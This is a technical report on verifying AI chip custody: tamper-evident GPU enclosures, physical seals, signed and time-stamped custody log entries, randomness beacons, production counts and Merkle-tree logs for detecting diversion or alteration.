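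Petrie and Aarne consider two positions for the boundary. It could run between the chip and the cooling plate, but would then have to be very thin and conduct heat well. Otherwise it could surround both, and the coolant would have to cross it. For air cooling, they suggest passing the air through a metallised foam that blocks any line of sight to the inside. For liquid cooling, pipes could go through the wall, or liquid could circulate in a closed loop inside and transfer its heat to a second loop at the wall.

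Cables are a problem for similar reasons. A GPU in a training cluster has to exchange data with many others, so its enclosure needs openings for power and fast network cables. Someone could also attach equipment to a cable outside the enclosure without touching any seal. A small enclosure around each chip would leave most of the cluster's connections outside, and Petrie and Aarne say data leaving such an enclosure should ideally be encrypted.

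Repairs may be the hardest part of sealing many GPUs in one large enclosure. Technicians would have to open it more often than a smaller one, and an attacker who opened it could reach many GPUs at once. Designers could include spare GPUs so that a sealed group keeps working after a few failures, much as solid-state drives include spare memory. This would suit Nvidia's NVL72 rack, where GPUs connect through central switches, better than the grid layouts Google uses for its own AI chips, where a failed device complicates data routing. Spares cost money, and someone would still have to open the enclosure eventually.

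False alarms also matter. If each of 10,000 sealed servers produced one every ten years, the site would have almost three a day. Tamper-evident seals would require someone to go and look each time, while a tamper-responding enclosure could react to the same fault by erasing keys in the middle of a training run or destroying working chips.

### The flexHEG proposals

Two reports from April 2025 set out the most detailed plans for putting AI chips in sealed enclosures. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. Each enclosure would protect one or more AI chips and a "guarantee processor" from physical interference. The guarantee processor is a separate chip that monitors the data going in and out and can sign statements about how the AI chips are used.

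In this design, breaking into the enclosure would erase the secret key that signs those statements. It could also permanently disable the AI chip, for example by blowing many microscopic fuses. Petrie and colleagues would keep the circuits that detect and respond to tampering separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody could trigger them remotely. An operator would have good reason to insist on this, since a foreign government could use a remote trigger to shut down a data centre.

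The enclosure could have a mesh of fine conductors in its walls to detect break-ins. Drilling through a wall would change the mesh's electrical resistance or capacitance, and a circuit inside would detect the change. The circuit needs a battery to keep working while the server is switched off, including during shipping.

A design without a battery would derive the device's secret key from measurements of the mesh's electrical properties each time the device starts. If someone cut through the mesh while the power was off, the measurements would change and the device could no longer produce the key. For a custody log, this would connect the seal to attestation, because a server with a damaged enclosure would fail to answer a challenge. Deriving the key might take seconds, whereas an active sensor could respond in roughly milliseconds, so Petrie and Aarne suggest using both.

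For the nearer term, they recommend something much simpler, a tamper-evident enclosure that data centres could fit to existing hardware. This would be the first project in a research programme costing $10 million to $100 million. They estimate that adapting existing methods would take 2 to 10 person-years, and they want results that data centres could use within one to three years. The team would study how data centres handle maintenance, choose among seals, locks and cameras, and then have outsiders try to defeat the enclosure.

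The estimate covers design and testing. It excludes any major advance in hardware security and the labour of attaching and checking seals at every site, which the IAEA's experience suggests would be considerable. Even so, 10 person-years of work would cost little compared with a large AI data centre, and the result would show whether operators could tolerate seals on their servers.

### Measuring an enclosure with radio waves

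Radio waves can monitor the whole space inside an enclosure instead of a particular lid or door. A transmitter inside sends out a signal, and a receiver measures how it reflects from the walls and contents. Opening the enclosure or inserting a tool changes the reflections. The same method could help secure cooling holes, because the sensor could measure the particular shape of the foam that fills them.

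The evidence for this approach was still limited when Petrie and Aarne wrote. Tests of the prototype they cite had used only metal probes, which reflect radio waves strongly. A plastic or ceramic tool might be harder to detect.

A radio system for a caged room could, in principle, detect a missing server as well as an opened door. It would be difficult to use in a working data centre, where moving technicians, opening doors and spinning fans can alter the radio reflections. The verifier would have to decide how much change to ignore, and a high threshold could hide the replacement of a server with a similar-looking box. The method would probably work best in a locked room that people seldom enter, such as a store for spare GPUs.

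*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft by Cankaya, proposes placing sensors in a data centre to help find hidden communication by detecting suspicious radio or sound signals from servers. These sensors would not by themselves show whether anyone had moved a server.

### How far to trust an intact seal

The IAEA reports that its electronic seals, cameras and other monitoring systems were available more than 99.9% of the time in the year to June 2025. The agency calculates this figure from the number of system failures and the number of uses, so it measures whether the equipment worked. A verifier of AI hardware would most like to know how often a seal would reveal a skilled attempt to open it, which this figure does not measure.

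Petrie and Aarne cite reports that some Cold War seals were defeated. For sealed electronics, they look at FIPS 140, a US government standard for cryptographic devices. As of April 2025, only four devices on sale had its highest physical security rating, and all came from IBM or a company called Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, although someone had broken an older IBM product. Petrie and Aarne think a well-resourced state could probably defeat even the best current enclosures, but they say the cost per device is hard to estimate.

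They are more optimistic about seals used in large numbers. An attacker who wanted a useful amount of computing power would have to open many servers, and one mistake could expose the whole operation. If an inspector checked every seal and had an independent 10% chance of noticing each opened one, an attacker who opened 50 servers would have about a 0.5% chance of escaping notice.

The assumption that seals detect tampering independently is doubtful. A method that leaves no visible trace on one seal will probably leave none on 50 seals of the same design. Cankaya points out that attackers can practise in secret on copies of a verification system and use only the methods that have proved reliable. Mixing seal designs would help. Replacing each design after some years would also help, because adversaries have longer to study an old one.

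For these reasons, Cankaya's system does not rely on seals alone to protect against tampering. He thinks full assurance against a highly capable adversary is unlikely in the near future, if possible at all. His design continuously monitors who enters the data centre and which devices they touch, and inspectors check random samples of any seals. Cameras, sensors or guards from diverse backgrounds would watch the verification equipment itself.

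Petrie and Aarne partly agree, since they also recommend several layers of protection and suggest that data centres could adapt their existing cameras. In a 2025 talk, *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, Aarne likewise proposed combining chip attestation with tamper-evident cameras and access controls that outsiders can verify. The designs differ mainly in how much they would depend on the enclosure. An enclosure that could withstand tampering by a state would let chips operate in a building that foreign inspectors never enter. Cankaya's approach requires continuous monitoring of the building, which an export regulator may struggle to obtain from thousands of private buyers.

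Seals that take skill and several hours to defeat may be enough for an exporter worried about smuggling, because they would make it much harder to empty thousands of boxes without anyone noticing. Inspectors under a treaty between rival powers should treat an intact seal as weaker evidence, because they have to assume that the opponent can use a state's best laboratories.

### Turning a seal into a log entry

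An electronic seal already records the times when someone opens or closes it. The "asymmetric" in the name of the IAEA's new seal refers to cryptography with a secret and a public key. A seal with its own secret key can sign its reports, and the log can then store a hash of each signed report as part of an integrity seal.

An inspector has to create the data for a metal seal or a particle tag by photographing its pattern. Two photographs of the same seal are never identical, because the light and camera angle change slightly, so a verifier cannot confirm a match by comparing their hashes. Software or a person has to decide whether the images are similar enough.

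The hash is still useful because it reveals whether someone has replaced the original photograph. Suppose a custodian breaks a seal in June, attaches a new one and replaces the January photograph in the files with a picture of the new seal. An inspector who compared the seal with the files would find a match. But if the log contains a hash of the original photograph, time-stamped in January, the replacement will not match that hash, and the inspector will know that someone changed the file.

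The log entry has to connect the seal to the hardware. It must record at least the seal's number, the identities of the chips or servers behind it, the opening it closes, and the person who attached it. Otherwise, a custodian could present an intact seal from one server as evidence about another.

When a technician repairs a server, the log needs to show the removal of the old seal, the work done and the attachment of the new one. No seal protects the chips in between, so they should be attested again just before the new seal goes on. If the custodian removed the old seal, someone else should attach the new one, following the IAEA's rule for operators.

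An inspector may find a damaged seal with no repair in the log. Cankaya warns that a technical mismatch does not show whether the cause was cheating or an accident, and recommends that the parties agree in advance how to investigate. For a server, the inspector could begin by powering it on and comparing the chips' identities with the log. If they match, the same device keys are probably still in place, but someone may have copied a key while the server was open. The inspector might then also ask for a hardware fingerprint or the camera footage since the last check.

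## Recording and time-stamping each change of custody

A custody log needs an entry whenever someone makes, moves, installs, opens, sells or destroys a piece of hardware. Each entry needs an integrity seal, which fixes the entry's contents and shows when the entry existed.

### What goes into an entry

The following fields would let a verifier trace a GPU or server from one custodian to the next.

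| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| Hardware identifiers | Printed serial number and the hash of the device certificate |
| Parent assembly | The board, server or rack that holds the item after the event |
| Event type | Manufacture, assembly, shipment, receipt, installation, repair, resale or destruction |
| Outgoing custodian | The party giving up responsibility for the item |
| Incoming custodian | The party taking responsibility for it |
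| Place | The site and, for installed hardware, the position in the rack |
| Time of the event | The time that the custodians state |
| Physical-seal reading | Seal numbers, their condition, and hashes of photographs or signed seal reports |
| Attestation result | Passed, failed or not done, with the hash of the full report |
| Public random value | A newly published number that nobody could have predicted |
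| Previous event | The hash of the item's last entry |

*Supply Chain Traceability* (Pease, Wallace and colleagues, 2025), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), proposes similar records for manufactured goods in general. It separates the time of an event from the time someone recorded it, because a company may record an event later and in a different system. A receipt recorded six weeks after a delivery may be honest, but a verifier would want to know the reason for the delay.

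Pease and colleagues assume that every item has a unique identifier reliably attached to it. This is a large assumption for most goods. AI chips with device keys come closer to meeting it, but only while they have power.

The parent field means that when a server moves, the log needs an entry for the server but not for each GPU inside it, because a verifier can find a GPU's location by looking up its parent. However, if someone removes a GPU without logging it, the log will still show it moving with the server. The custodian therefore has to attest all the GPUs in a server from time to time, and the entry should list each GPU that responded.

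Custodians should fill in every field, because a blank could be either an oversight or an attempt to hide a failed check. If a server is in its box, for example, they should write "not done" in the attestation field and sign that statement.

Full attestation reports can be long, so an entry can hold a report's hash and a link to the report. Pease and colleagues warn that linked material may be stored in a company's own systems and become hard to obtain, and recommend that the record itself contain everything essential. That would include the identity of each GPU, the attestation result, and the software that checked the attestation.

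The previous-event field links an item's entries into a chain by storing the hash of the entry before. If someone changes a server's factory entry, its hash will no longer match the one stored in the shipment entry that follows. The field also exposes a custodian who sells the same server to two buyers, because both sale entries will contain the same previous-event hash. The chain can't reveal a change to the newest entry, because no later entry stores its hash yet.

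### The integrity seal

The integrity seal takes four steps to make. H is a hash function and ‖ means joining strings together, as before:

e = the fields of the entry, written in a fixed format

h = H(e)

a = signature of the outgoing custodian on h

b = signature of the incoming custodian on h

t = time stamp on H(h ‖ a ‖ b)

The seal consists of h, a, b and t. The next entry for the same item contains H(e ‖ a ‖ b ‖ t), which fixes the earlier entry's fields, signatures and time stamp.

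The fixed format matters because a hash depends on every character. "Rack 12" and "rack 12" have different hashes, and so do two files that list the same fields in a different order. Pease and colleagues describe several ways to avoid this problem. The parties can agree on strict rules for order, spacing and encoding in a text or binary format, or the log can store the exact bytes that the custodians signed. Storing the bytes seems safer for records that must last for years, because a later software update could otherwise change the encoding and make an intact entry look altered.

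To check an entry, a verifier computes the hash of the stored fields, compares it with h, and checks both signatures and the time stamp. The verifier then looks up the previous event and compares its hash too.

The time stamp covers the signatures because a signing key may later be stolen. If a reseller goes bankrupt and a thief obtains its key, the thief could sign a false receipt and date it three years earlier. Time-stamping every signature lets the verifier reject any signature first stamped after the reseller's certificate stopped being valid, while still accepting the older ones. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001) recommends that users get the time stamp within minutes or hours of signing.

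### What two signatures add

Both custodians sign the same hash, so they have to agree on every field. If a seller writes that it handed over eight GPUs and the buyer finds seven, the buyer will refuse to sign, and the dispute starts on the day of delivery. A buyer who has signed will find it hard to claim later that a GPU was missing.

A shipment usually needs two handovers, from the sender to a carrier and from the carrier to the recipient. In Pease and colleagues' design, the sender writes a "ship" record and the recipient later writes a "receive" record that links to it. This works even if the two companies use different systems, and a shipment without a matching receipt is easy to find. Joint signatures make it clearer who is responsible at each moment, but a recipient could delay the process by refusing to sign. A log could use joint signatures at the loading dock and fall back on separate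 records when the parties disagree.

Some events involve only one custodian. If a cloud company's own technician installs a server, two signatures from the same company are worth little more than one. The second signature should come from someone with a different employer, such as an auditor.

Two signatures also cannot prevent a false entry when the custodians collude, as prosecutors allege in the Supermicro case. A time stamp would not expose it, so the log needs a third source of evidence. A carrier could sign for the weight and destination of the load, or customs officers could sign for an inspection. The GPUs can also provide a signed attestation, which neither company can produce without access to the device keys.

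Custodians who can choose the third-party auditor may pick a friendly one. To prevent this, a log could use a public random value to choose the auditor from a list after both custodians have fixed the time and place of the handover. The custodians could not predict which auditor would come, though they could still try to bribe that person at the handover.

### How time-stamping developed

In the design above, the custodians state when an event happened, and an outside service provides evidence of when the record existed. The design uses an outside service because a signing time inside a message gives no assurance unless there is reason to trust its accuracy, as NIST warns in its guidance on digital signatures.

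*How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) begins with the example of a laboratory notebook. Scientists number and date its pages, leave none blank, and sometimes have a notary stamp it, so a later insertion would leave traces. Someone can alter a digital file without leaving such traces. The simplest replacement for the notebook would be a service that stores a copy of every document with its date of arrival, but the service could read the documents and might lose them.

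Sending the service only a hash solves the privacy problem, and the service does not have to store anything if it adds the date, signs the result and returns it to the client. But a dishonest service could still sign a false date for a client it wanted to help.

Haber and Stornetta's first answer to this was to link the certificates together. The service's certificate for the nth request is

Cₙ = (n, tₙ, idₙ, yₙ; Lₙ)

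where tₙ is the time, idₙ identifies the client and yₙ is the hash that the client submitted. The linking part Lₙ comes from the previous request:

Lₙ = (tₙ₋₁, idₙ₋₁, yₙ₋₁, H(Lₙ₋₁))

After handling the next request, the service also tells the client who made that request. A verifier who doubts a certificate can ask the next client for their certificate, which should contain the disputed hash, and can continue along the chain for as long as seems useful.

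To backdate a custody entry to last spring, the service would have to insert the entry's hash among certificates it gave to other clients then, which would require finding a hash collision. It cannot postdate an entry either, since the certificate would have to include requests that nobody has made yet. The remaining attack is to invent a chain of false clients long enough that the verifier gives up. The method also depends on some clients keeping their certificates, so Haber and Stornetta describe a version that links each request to several others.

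Their other scheme chooses witnesses by lottery. The hash of the document seeds a random-number generator, which selects k clients. Each of them signs the hash with the current time. If a share ε of the clients is dishonest, a cheat has to try about (1/ε)ᵏ documents before one happens to select only dishonest witnesses. With one client in ten dishonest, that means about 10 billion attempts for 10 witnesses, which would be little work for a company with a data centre, and about 10²⁵ attempts for 25 witnesses.

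Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992), in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, reduced the work of checking the records by combining many hashes in a Merkle tree, whose single top value commits to all of them. They suggested printing the top value in a newspaper every day, since libraries in many places would keep copies. In a tree with 100,000 documents, a client needs only about 17 hashes to connect a document to the printed value.

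The common standard today, RFC 3161, returned to the simpler model of a trusted authority. Adams and colleagues, who wrote it, describe the following exchange:

1. The client sends the authority a hash, the name of the hash function and, ideally, a nonce.
2. The authority checks that it accepts the hash function and that the hash has the right length. It does not examine the hash in any other way.
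3. The authority returns a signed token with the hash, the time, a unique serial number and the nonce.
4. The client checks the signature, the hash and the nonce, and rejects the token if any of them is wrong.

The authority never sees the custody entry, and the token does not name the client. An operator could therefore use a commercial time-stamping service without revealing how many GPUs it has moved, although the service could still count the requests.

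The token can include the accuracy of its time. If two tokens are each accurate to within one second, a verifier can normally put them in order only if their times are more than two seconds apart. This limit hardly matters for a week-long lorry delivery. It could matter for two entries from the same repair, but the previous-event field already records their order.

Trusting an RFC 3161 token means trusting one authority and its key. Adams and colleagues write that if someone steals the key, nobody can trust any token signed with it, even one issued before the theft. They suggest that an audit trail of all issued tokens may help to separate genuine tokens from false ones, and that another solution is to get tokens from two authorities. Rival states could each run an authority and require both tokens on every entry, so that falsifying a date would need the help of both authorities.

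Old time stamps also weaken as computers and attacks improve. An entry made at the factory may still need to be convincing when someone destroys the GPU many years later. The keeper of the log can renew a time stamp by adding a new one with stronger cryptography before anyone breaks the old method. Haber and Stornetta proposed renewing only the certificate. Bayer and colleagues corrected this by showing that the new stamp must cover the document as well. Otherwise, someone who later learned to find collisions in the old hash function could make a different document that fits the renewed certificate.

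### Fixing an event between two times

A time stamp shows that a record existed by a certain time, but not when it was made. A custodian could write a receipt in March and have it stamped in June.

Bayer and colleagues explain how to establish that a document was created before or after a given moment. To show that it existed before that moment, its author has to cause an event that others can observe, such as by publishing the document's hash. To show that it was created after that moment, the author has to include something that nobody could have predicted before then.

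A randomness beacon is a convenient source of unpredictable values. The prototype that NIST runs publishes 512 random bits every 60 seconds. NIST numbers, times and signs each block, and includes the hash of the previous one, so it could not secretly change an old value. Suppose a custody entry contains the value from 14:02 and has a time stamp from 14:09. The completed entry was then made within those seven minutes:

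time of random value < time of record < time of time stamp

Like the time stamp alone, the bracket dates the record, not the server's movement. Even an honest clerk may write most of an entry in advance and add the random value at the end.

The random value is more useful when it is part of the challenge to the hardware. The verifier's software can compute a nonce as H(random value ‖ entry number) and have every GPU in the server sign it. No GPU could have signed that nonce before the value was public, so the attestation must have happened between the same two limits. This shows that the device keys were used during those seven minutes, but it doesn't show where the keys were.

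For a boxed server, a technician could photograph the physical seal next to a screen showing the random value. The photograph would be weaker evidence than a GPU's signature, because someone could edit the value into an old picture.

A verifier who distrusts the United States may worry that NIST could know its beacon's values in advance. The parties could hash together the values from two beacons, one run by each side. The result would be unpredictable as long as at least one operator kept its value secret until publication.

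Network failures will sometimes widen the interval between the earliest and latest possible times for an entry. If a warehouse is offline for a day, it can get time stamps for its entries when the connection returns. The log should show the wider interval instead of replacing it with the custodian's stated time. A site whose connection often fails on delivery days warrants a visit.

### One server from factory to shredder

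Some servers have eight GPUs on one board, a common alternative to the four-GPU trays in Nvidia's NVL72 racks. In one such server, GPU 5 might fail and GPU 9 replace it.

| Event | What changes in the log | What happens to the physical seals |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolment | Each GPU gets its first entry, with no parent, outgoing custodian or previous event | None exist yet |
| Assembly | The server gets its first entry and becomes the parent of GPUs 1 to 8 | The server maker attests the GPUs, then seals the server and its box |
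| Shipment | The carrier becomes custodian | The carrier reads the box seal and leaves it in place |
| Receipt | The cloud company becomes custodian, and the place changes | The company reads both seals and breaks the one on the box |
| Installation | A rack becomes the server's parent, and the entry includes a new attestation | The server seal stays, and the rack needs a new one |
| Replacement | GPU 5 loses its parent and goes to the chip maker. The server becomes the parent of GPU 9 | The server and the rack both need new seals |
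| Resale | The buyer becomes custodian. The server has no rack as its parent, and the place changes | The server seal stays. The box needs a new seal, as does the rack that the server left |
| Destruction | The server and GPUs 1 to 4 and 6 to 9 get their final entries | A witness reads the remaining seals before anyone breaks them |

The server and its GPUs need about 25 entries over their lives, counting the resale as one entry and leaving out GPU 9's history before the repair and GPU 5's after it. Logging each GPU separately at every movement would take about 65 entries.

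The chip maker should enrol each GPU in the log when it issues the device certificate. No earlier custodian can countersign this first entry, so it depends more on one company than any later entry does. A separate packaging company or an inspector stationed at the factory could also sign it.

GPUs have no power during shipment and can't produce attestations, so the log relies on physical seals between the attestation at assembly and the next one. The cloud company can shorten this gap by powering on the server and running an attestation when it arrives. If the server first sits in a warehouse for three months, the seals have to cover those months too.

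After a technician replaces a GPU, all eight GPUs now in the server respond to a fresh challenge before someone else reseals the server. If the technician replaces the whole board, every GPU on it needs a log entry.

The GPU that comes out is harder to identify, because a failed GPU may be unable to answer a challenge, leaving only its printed serial number. A dishonest custodian could declare a working GPU broken, keep it, and send the maker a different dead GPU with a copied label. To make this harder, the removal could be logged as unfinished until the maker has received the GPU, examined it and signed for it. The maker may be able to identify a chip that no longer starts, though perhaps not one that is badly burnt.

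The buyer of a used server inherits its history and should check that history before paying, including by attesting the GPUs. The buyer can then give the server a new local identity. Some buyers won't take part in the log, so the last entry for their servers will have only the seller's signature. The log should list those servers as unaccounted for, not sold. Sellers also break up old servers for parts, and each GPU sold separately needs its own entry.

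**Destruction.** A false record of destruction is especially useful to a cheat, because inspectors stop looking for a GPU they believe was shredded. Pease and colleagues suggest a future "dispose" record that would cover both disconnection from a system and physical destruction. An AI custody log should record the two separately, because an owner can reconnect a disconnected GPU.

A shredded GPU cannot answer a challenge, so each GPU should attest shortly before it is shredded, and an independent witness should watch it go from the server into the shredder. The maker can then revoke its certificate. If a device later answers a challenge with that GPU's key, the verifier will know that the log entry recording its destruction was false or that someone copied the key. However, revocation does not stop a surviving GPU from working, and its owner could use it for training without ever attesting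 it.

### The workload in a large fleet

A fleet of 100,000 GPUs would fill 12,500 of these servers. If the operator replaced 5% of its GPUs each year, it would make 5,000 replacements, or about 14 a day. The 5% rate is an illustrative assumption. At 2%, the operator would make five or six replacements a day, and at 10%, about 27.

Each replacement produces two entries, one for the attestation of eight GPUs and one for the new server seal. If that added half an hour to every repair at a site with 100,000 GPUs, the extra work would take about seven hours a day. That is roughly one person on duty every day of the year, a modest addition for a site of that size.

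The effect on the seals is larger. If GPUs fail independently, a server has a 0.95⁸, or about 66%, chance of going a year without a replacement, so about 4,200 servers would lose their original seal in the first year. After three years, technicians would have opened about 71% of the servers at least once for a failed GPU, and they open servers for other reasons too. For most of an older fleet, a verifier would be relying on seals attached at the data centre, not at the factory.

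If it takes 30 days to return each GPU to the maker and examine it, about 410 will be in transit at any time. An export regulator may care about even a few dozen chips, so it would want to follow these returns closely. The log can help by listing every removal still unfinished after, say, 45 days.

Cryptography is a small part of the work of keeping a custody log. Haber and Stornetta suggested that a company could put the hash of each day's documents in a log and time-stamp only the log. An operator could do this with its custody entries, but the interval in which each event must have occurred would then be up to a day long. Time-stamping a batch every few minutes would take little more effort and keep the intervals short.

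Haber and Stornetta noted another benefit of routine time-stamping. A company often learns only later which of its documents are incriminating, and by then it cannot alter them unnoticed. For example, an operator that lost some GPUs through carelessness would be unable to hide the loss a year later by secretly changing its log. This benefit would not extend to a planned diversion, because the people involved would know from the start which entries to falsify.

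### Fitting into existing standards

Chip makers, carriers and cloud companies already keep their own shipping and stock records. A custody log will be easier to adopt if it can use those records.

The NIST draft offers five types of record, for making, assembling, shipping, receiving and "employing" an item (putting it into operation). These cover a server's life up to its installation. Pease and colleagues leave returns, refurbishment, transfers and disposal to future work, so the second half of the eight-GPU example would need new record types.

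In this design, each company or industry group can keep its own records. A link from one record to another contains an address, the information needed to request the record, and a hash for checking the response. The request can include a second hash that serves as a password and is made from details such as the record's time. A second-hand buyer who received this information from the seller could look up a server's history without an account with its manufacturer.

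NIST published the final version of its manufacturing supply chain traceability meta-framework in September 2026. The abstract of *Supply Chain Traceability Principles*, by Pease, Wallace and colleagues, describes it as a way to link events across industries without a central repository, while companies share only the data that others need. It comes with example Python software, which was still under review when NIST announced the release in *Finalized Manufacturing Supply Chain Traceability Meta-Framework*.

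GS1, the organisation behind most retail barcodes, has a standard called EPCIS for exchanging data about supply-chain events. An EPCIS event records what happened to which items, when, where and why. It has separate fields for the time of the event and the time of recording, and it can name the parties that held the items before and after. One type of event records that items are together in a container. Another, added in version 2.0, can record that a part belongs to a larger asset, such as a GPU in a server.

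EPCIS does not require both parties to sign an event or each event to contain the hash of the previous one. A custody log could use EPCIS for the fields and add the signatures and hashes. Carriers and warehouses that already produce EPCIS data would then have less to change. The attestation result and the seal reading would need extra fields, and everyone would have to agree on their format before the hashes could match.

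### Chips that never enter the log

Even a perfectly kept custody log has no record of a chip that was never enrolled. Someone planning a hidden data centre would prefer such chips, because inspectors would have no record to follow up. A custody log can therefore help with the kind of search for hidden data centres described by Baker and colleagues only if the verifier knows how many chips the log should contain.

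The verifier can estimate this number from the factory's output. A factory makes many chips at once on a silicon wafer and cuts the wafer into pieces called dies. A packaging plant then mounts the dies, usually with stacks of memory, to make finished GPUs. The expected number of GPUs is

N = W × D × y × p / m

where W is the number of wafers, D is the number of dies on each, y is the share of dies that pass their tests, p is the share of packaged GPUs that pass theirs, and m is the number of dies in each GPU.

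In a hypothetical example, a factory makes 1,000 wafers with 60 dies each, and 70% of the dies work. If each GPU needs two dies, as Nvidia's B200 does, and 95% of the packages pass testing, the factory produces 19,950 GPUs. This estimate is sensitive to the die yield. If the true yield were 72%, the factory would have produced 20,520 GPUs, and a maker that reported 70% could keep 570 of them out of the log, enough for 71 eight-GPU servers.

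Yields vary between products and improve with experience, and manufacturers guard the figures closely. An outsider would struggle to show that 70% was false. The verifier would do better to count objects than to rely on percentages. If every die had a number based on its wafer and its position there, the records of the factory and the packaging plant would have to satisfy a simple balance:

dies made = dies in enrolled GPUs + dies scrapped + dies in stock

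Pease and colleagues mention a possible future "split" record for cases like cutting a wafer into chips, and that record could hold these numbers. Scrap would be the weak point in the balance, because a maker could record working dies as faulty and package them elsewhere. An inspector could retest a random sample of the rejects and watch the maker destroy them.

The packaging plant may be the best place to count GPUs, since each package becomes at most one. Memory shipments to the plant provide a cross-check, because every GPU of a given model needs a fixed number of memory stacks. If the memory makers shipped enough for 21,000 GPUs and the log has 19,500 enrolments, the plant should be able to show the unused or ruined stacks for the other 1,500. The check works best when the memory comes from a different company, preferably in a different country.

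*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) sets out a plan for halting large AI training runs. The plan includes a global registry of computing supply, a chain of custody for chips, monitoring of key materials and controls on production. A production limit would give the verifier another total to compare with the log, but it would also give a maker that wanted to exceed the limit another reason to understate its yield.

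Some companies already have commercial reasons to trace chips back to the factory. *Chip Traceability Viewpoint* (Andersen, Eilertson and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google and Microsoft staff said at a NIST event in January 2026 that cloud providers have to verify that their hardware is authentic and cannot do so alone. A speaker from IBM described using production-line data to detect malicious tampering without destroying the chip. These companies mainly want to avoid counterfeit or altered chips. A regulator also wants to know about genuine chips that were diverted, which a cloud company has less reason to investigate.

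Owners of chips made before the log began could enrol them by a deadline, with an attestation in place of a factory entry. The verifier could then compare the number enrolled with the maker's past sales. The difference would include chips that had failed, chips whose owners ignored the deadline and chips that someone was hiding, which would be hard to tell apart. A regulator could begin with the largest past buyers, whose invoices show how many GPUs they should be able to account for.

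## Making past entries impossible to change unnoticed

Once a maker has enrolled its chips, their entries have to stay in the log. Integrity seals make it hard for the log's keeper to alter an entry without the custodians' signing keys, but the keeper can delete an entry without any keys. To hide the resale of 500 servers, for example, the keeper could remove the 500 entries, and a verifier who had never seen them would have no seal to check.

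### Hash chains

The simplest protection is to link every entry in the log to the one before it, whichever server it concerns. If eₙ is the nth entry, the keeper computes

cₙ = H(cₙ₋₁ ‖ eₙ)

and publishes the latest value. This value depends on every earlier entry, so deleting or changing any of them gives a different result.

Anyone can compute a hash, so a keeper who controls the whole chain can delete the resale entries, recompute every value after them and publish the result. An ordinary computer could do this for two million entries in seconds. The new chain would contain no errors, and only someone who had kept a value from the old one would notice the change.

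Checking a chain is also slow. A verifier needs every later entry to confirm that an early one is in the chain. Even if the keeper chained 32-byte hashes of the entries instead of the entries themselves, the verifier could need 64 megabytes of hashes for a log of two million entries.

### A Merkle tree with four entries

A Merkle tree, which Bayer and colleagues used to combine time stamps, makes these checks much shorter. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, define two kinds of hash for such a tree. A leaf hash covers one entry, and a node hash covers the two hashes below it:

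leaf = H(0 ‖ entry)

node = H(1 ‖ left ‖ right)

The leading 0 or 1 stops anyone from passing off a pair of hashes from inside the tree as an entry.

Nobody would want to compute SHA-256 by hand, so this example uses a toy hash that keeps only the last two digits of a sum. Each entry is a two-digit number:

leaf = last two digits of (7 × entry + 1)

node = last two digits of (3 × left + 7 × right)

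| Event | Entry | Leaf hash |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | 12 | 85 |
| Shipment | 25 | 76 |
| Receipt | 38 | 67 |
| Installation | 41 | 88 |

The keeper combines the leaves in pairs, then combines the two results to get the root:

left node: 3 × 85 + 7 × 76 = 787, which gives 87

right node: 3 × 67 + 7 × 88 = 817, which gives 17

root: 3 × 87 + 7 × 17 = 380, which gives 80

An **inclusion proof** lets a verifier who knows the root, 80, check that the receipt is in the log. The verifier computes the receipt's leaf hash, 67. The keeper supplies the two hashes the verifier lacks, 88 for the installation and 87 for the left node. The verifier combines 67 with 88 to get 17, then 87 with 17 to get 80, which matches the root. If the receipt had been 39 instead of 38, the same steps would have given 27.

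**Consistency proof.** Suppose the verifier first visited when the log had only three entries. The receipt had no partner then, so its leaf hash, 67, was combined directly with 87. The calculation was 3 × 87 + 7 × 67 = 730, which gives a root of 30. To show that the present log only adds to the old one, the keeper supplies 67, 88 and 87. The verifier combines 87 and 67 to get the old root, 30, then uses all three hashes to get the new root, 80. Both roots were therefore computed from the same first three entries.

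If a toy hash had only 100 possible values, the keeper could easily cheat by trying false hashes until some fitted. Nobody knows a practical way to do this with SHA-256.

The proofs stay short as the log grows, because each level of the tree halves the number of remaining branches. Doubling the number of events adds only one hash to each proof. For two million events, an inclusion proof needs up to 21 hashes, or 672 bytes, and a consistency proof needs at most 22, or 704 bytes. At about 25 entries for each eight-GPU server, two million events would cover the lifetimes of 80,000 servers, which contain 640,000 GPUs.

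### Lessons from website certificates

The best-known logs of this kind record the certificates that browsers use to check that they have reached the right website. Malvai, Falzon and colleagues (2026) recall in *SoK*, a survey of related data structures, that attackers compromised the certificate authorities DigiNotar and Comodo in 2011. A false certificate from any one authority can undermine the security of users everywhere. Certificate Transparency addresses this by putting certificates in public Merkle-tree logs, and modern browsers reject certificates that aren't in any log. RFC 9162, by Laurie and colleagues, replaced the original specification, RFC 6962.

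The system detects false certificates but does not prevent them. Whoever submits a certificate gets back a signed, time-stamped promise to add it to the log. Website owners can check new entries for certificates they never requested. Anyone who holds a promise can later demand an inclusion proof, and if the log's operator cannot provide one, the signed promise is evidence of misconduct.

Laurie and colleagues note that the same mechanism could log any kind of data. For custody events, the keeper could skip the promise and provide an inclusion proof straight away, because a lorry driver can wait a few seconds at the loading dock, while a browser needs an answer at once. Custodians would also have to check the log for false entries, as website owners do. For example, a cloud company that read the log would be the first to know that an entry recording its receipt of 500 servers was false.

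### Finding the current holder

An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log, but not that it is the latest one about that item. A seller could present a genuine proof that it received a GPU in 2025 and leave out the 2026 entry for the GPU's sale. Malvai and colleagues explain that in a chronological log, the only way to establish an item's current state is to go through the whole log and collect every entry about it.

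A keyed map avoids this search. The key is a chip's identifier, such as the hash of its device certificate, and the value is the chip's latest custody entry. The map is also a tree of hashes, but its entries are arranged by key instead of by date. A search starts at the root and goes left if the key's first binary digit is 0 or right if it is 1, then does the same with the next digit.

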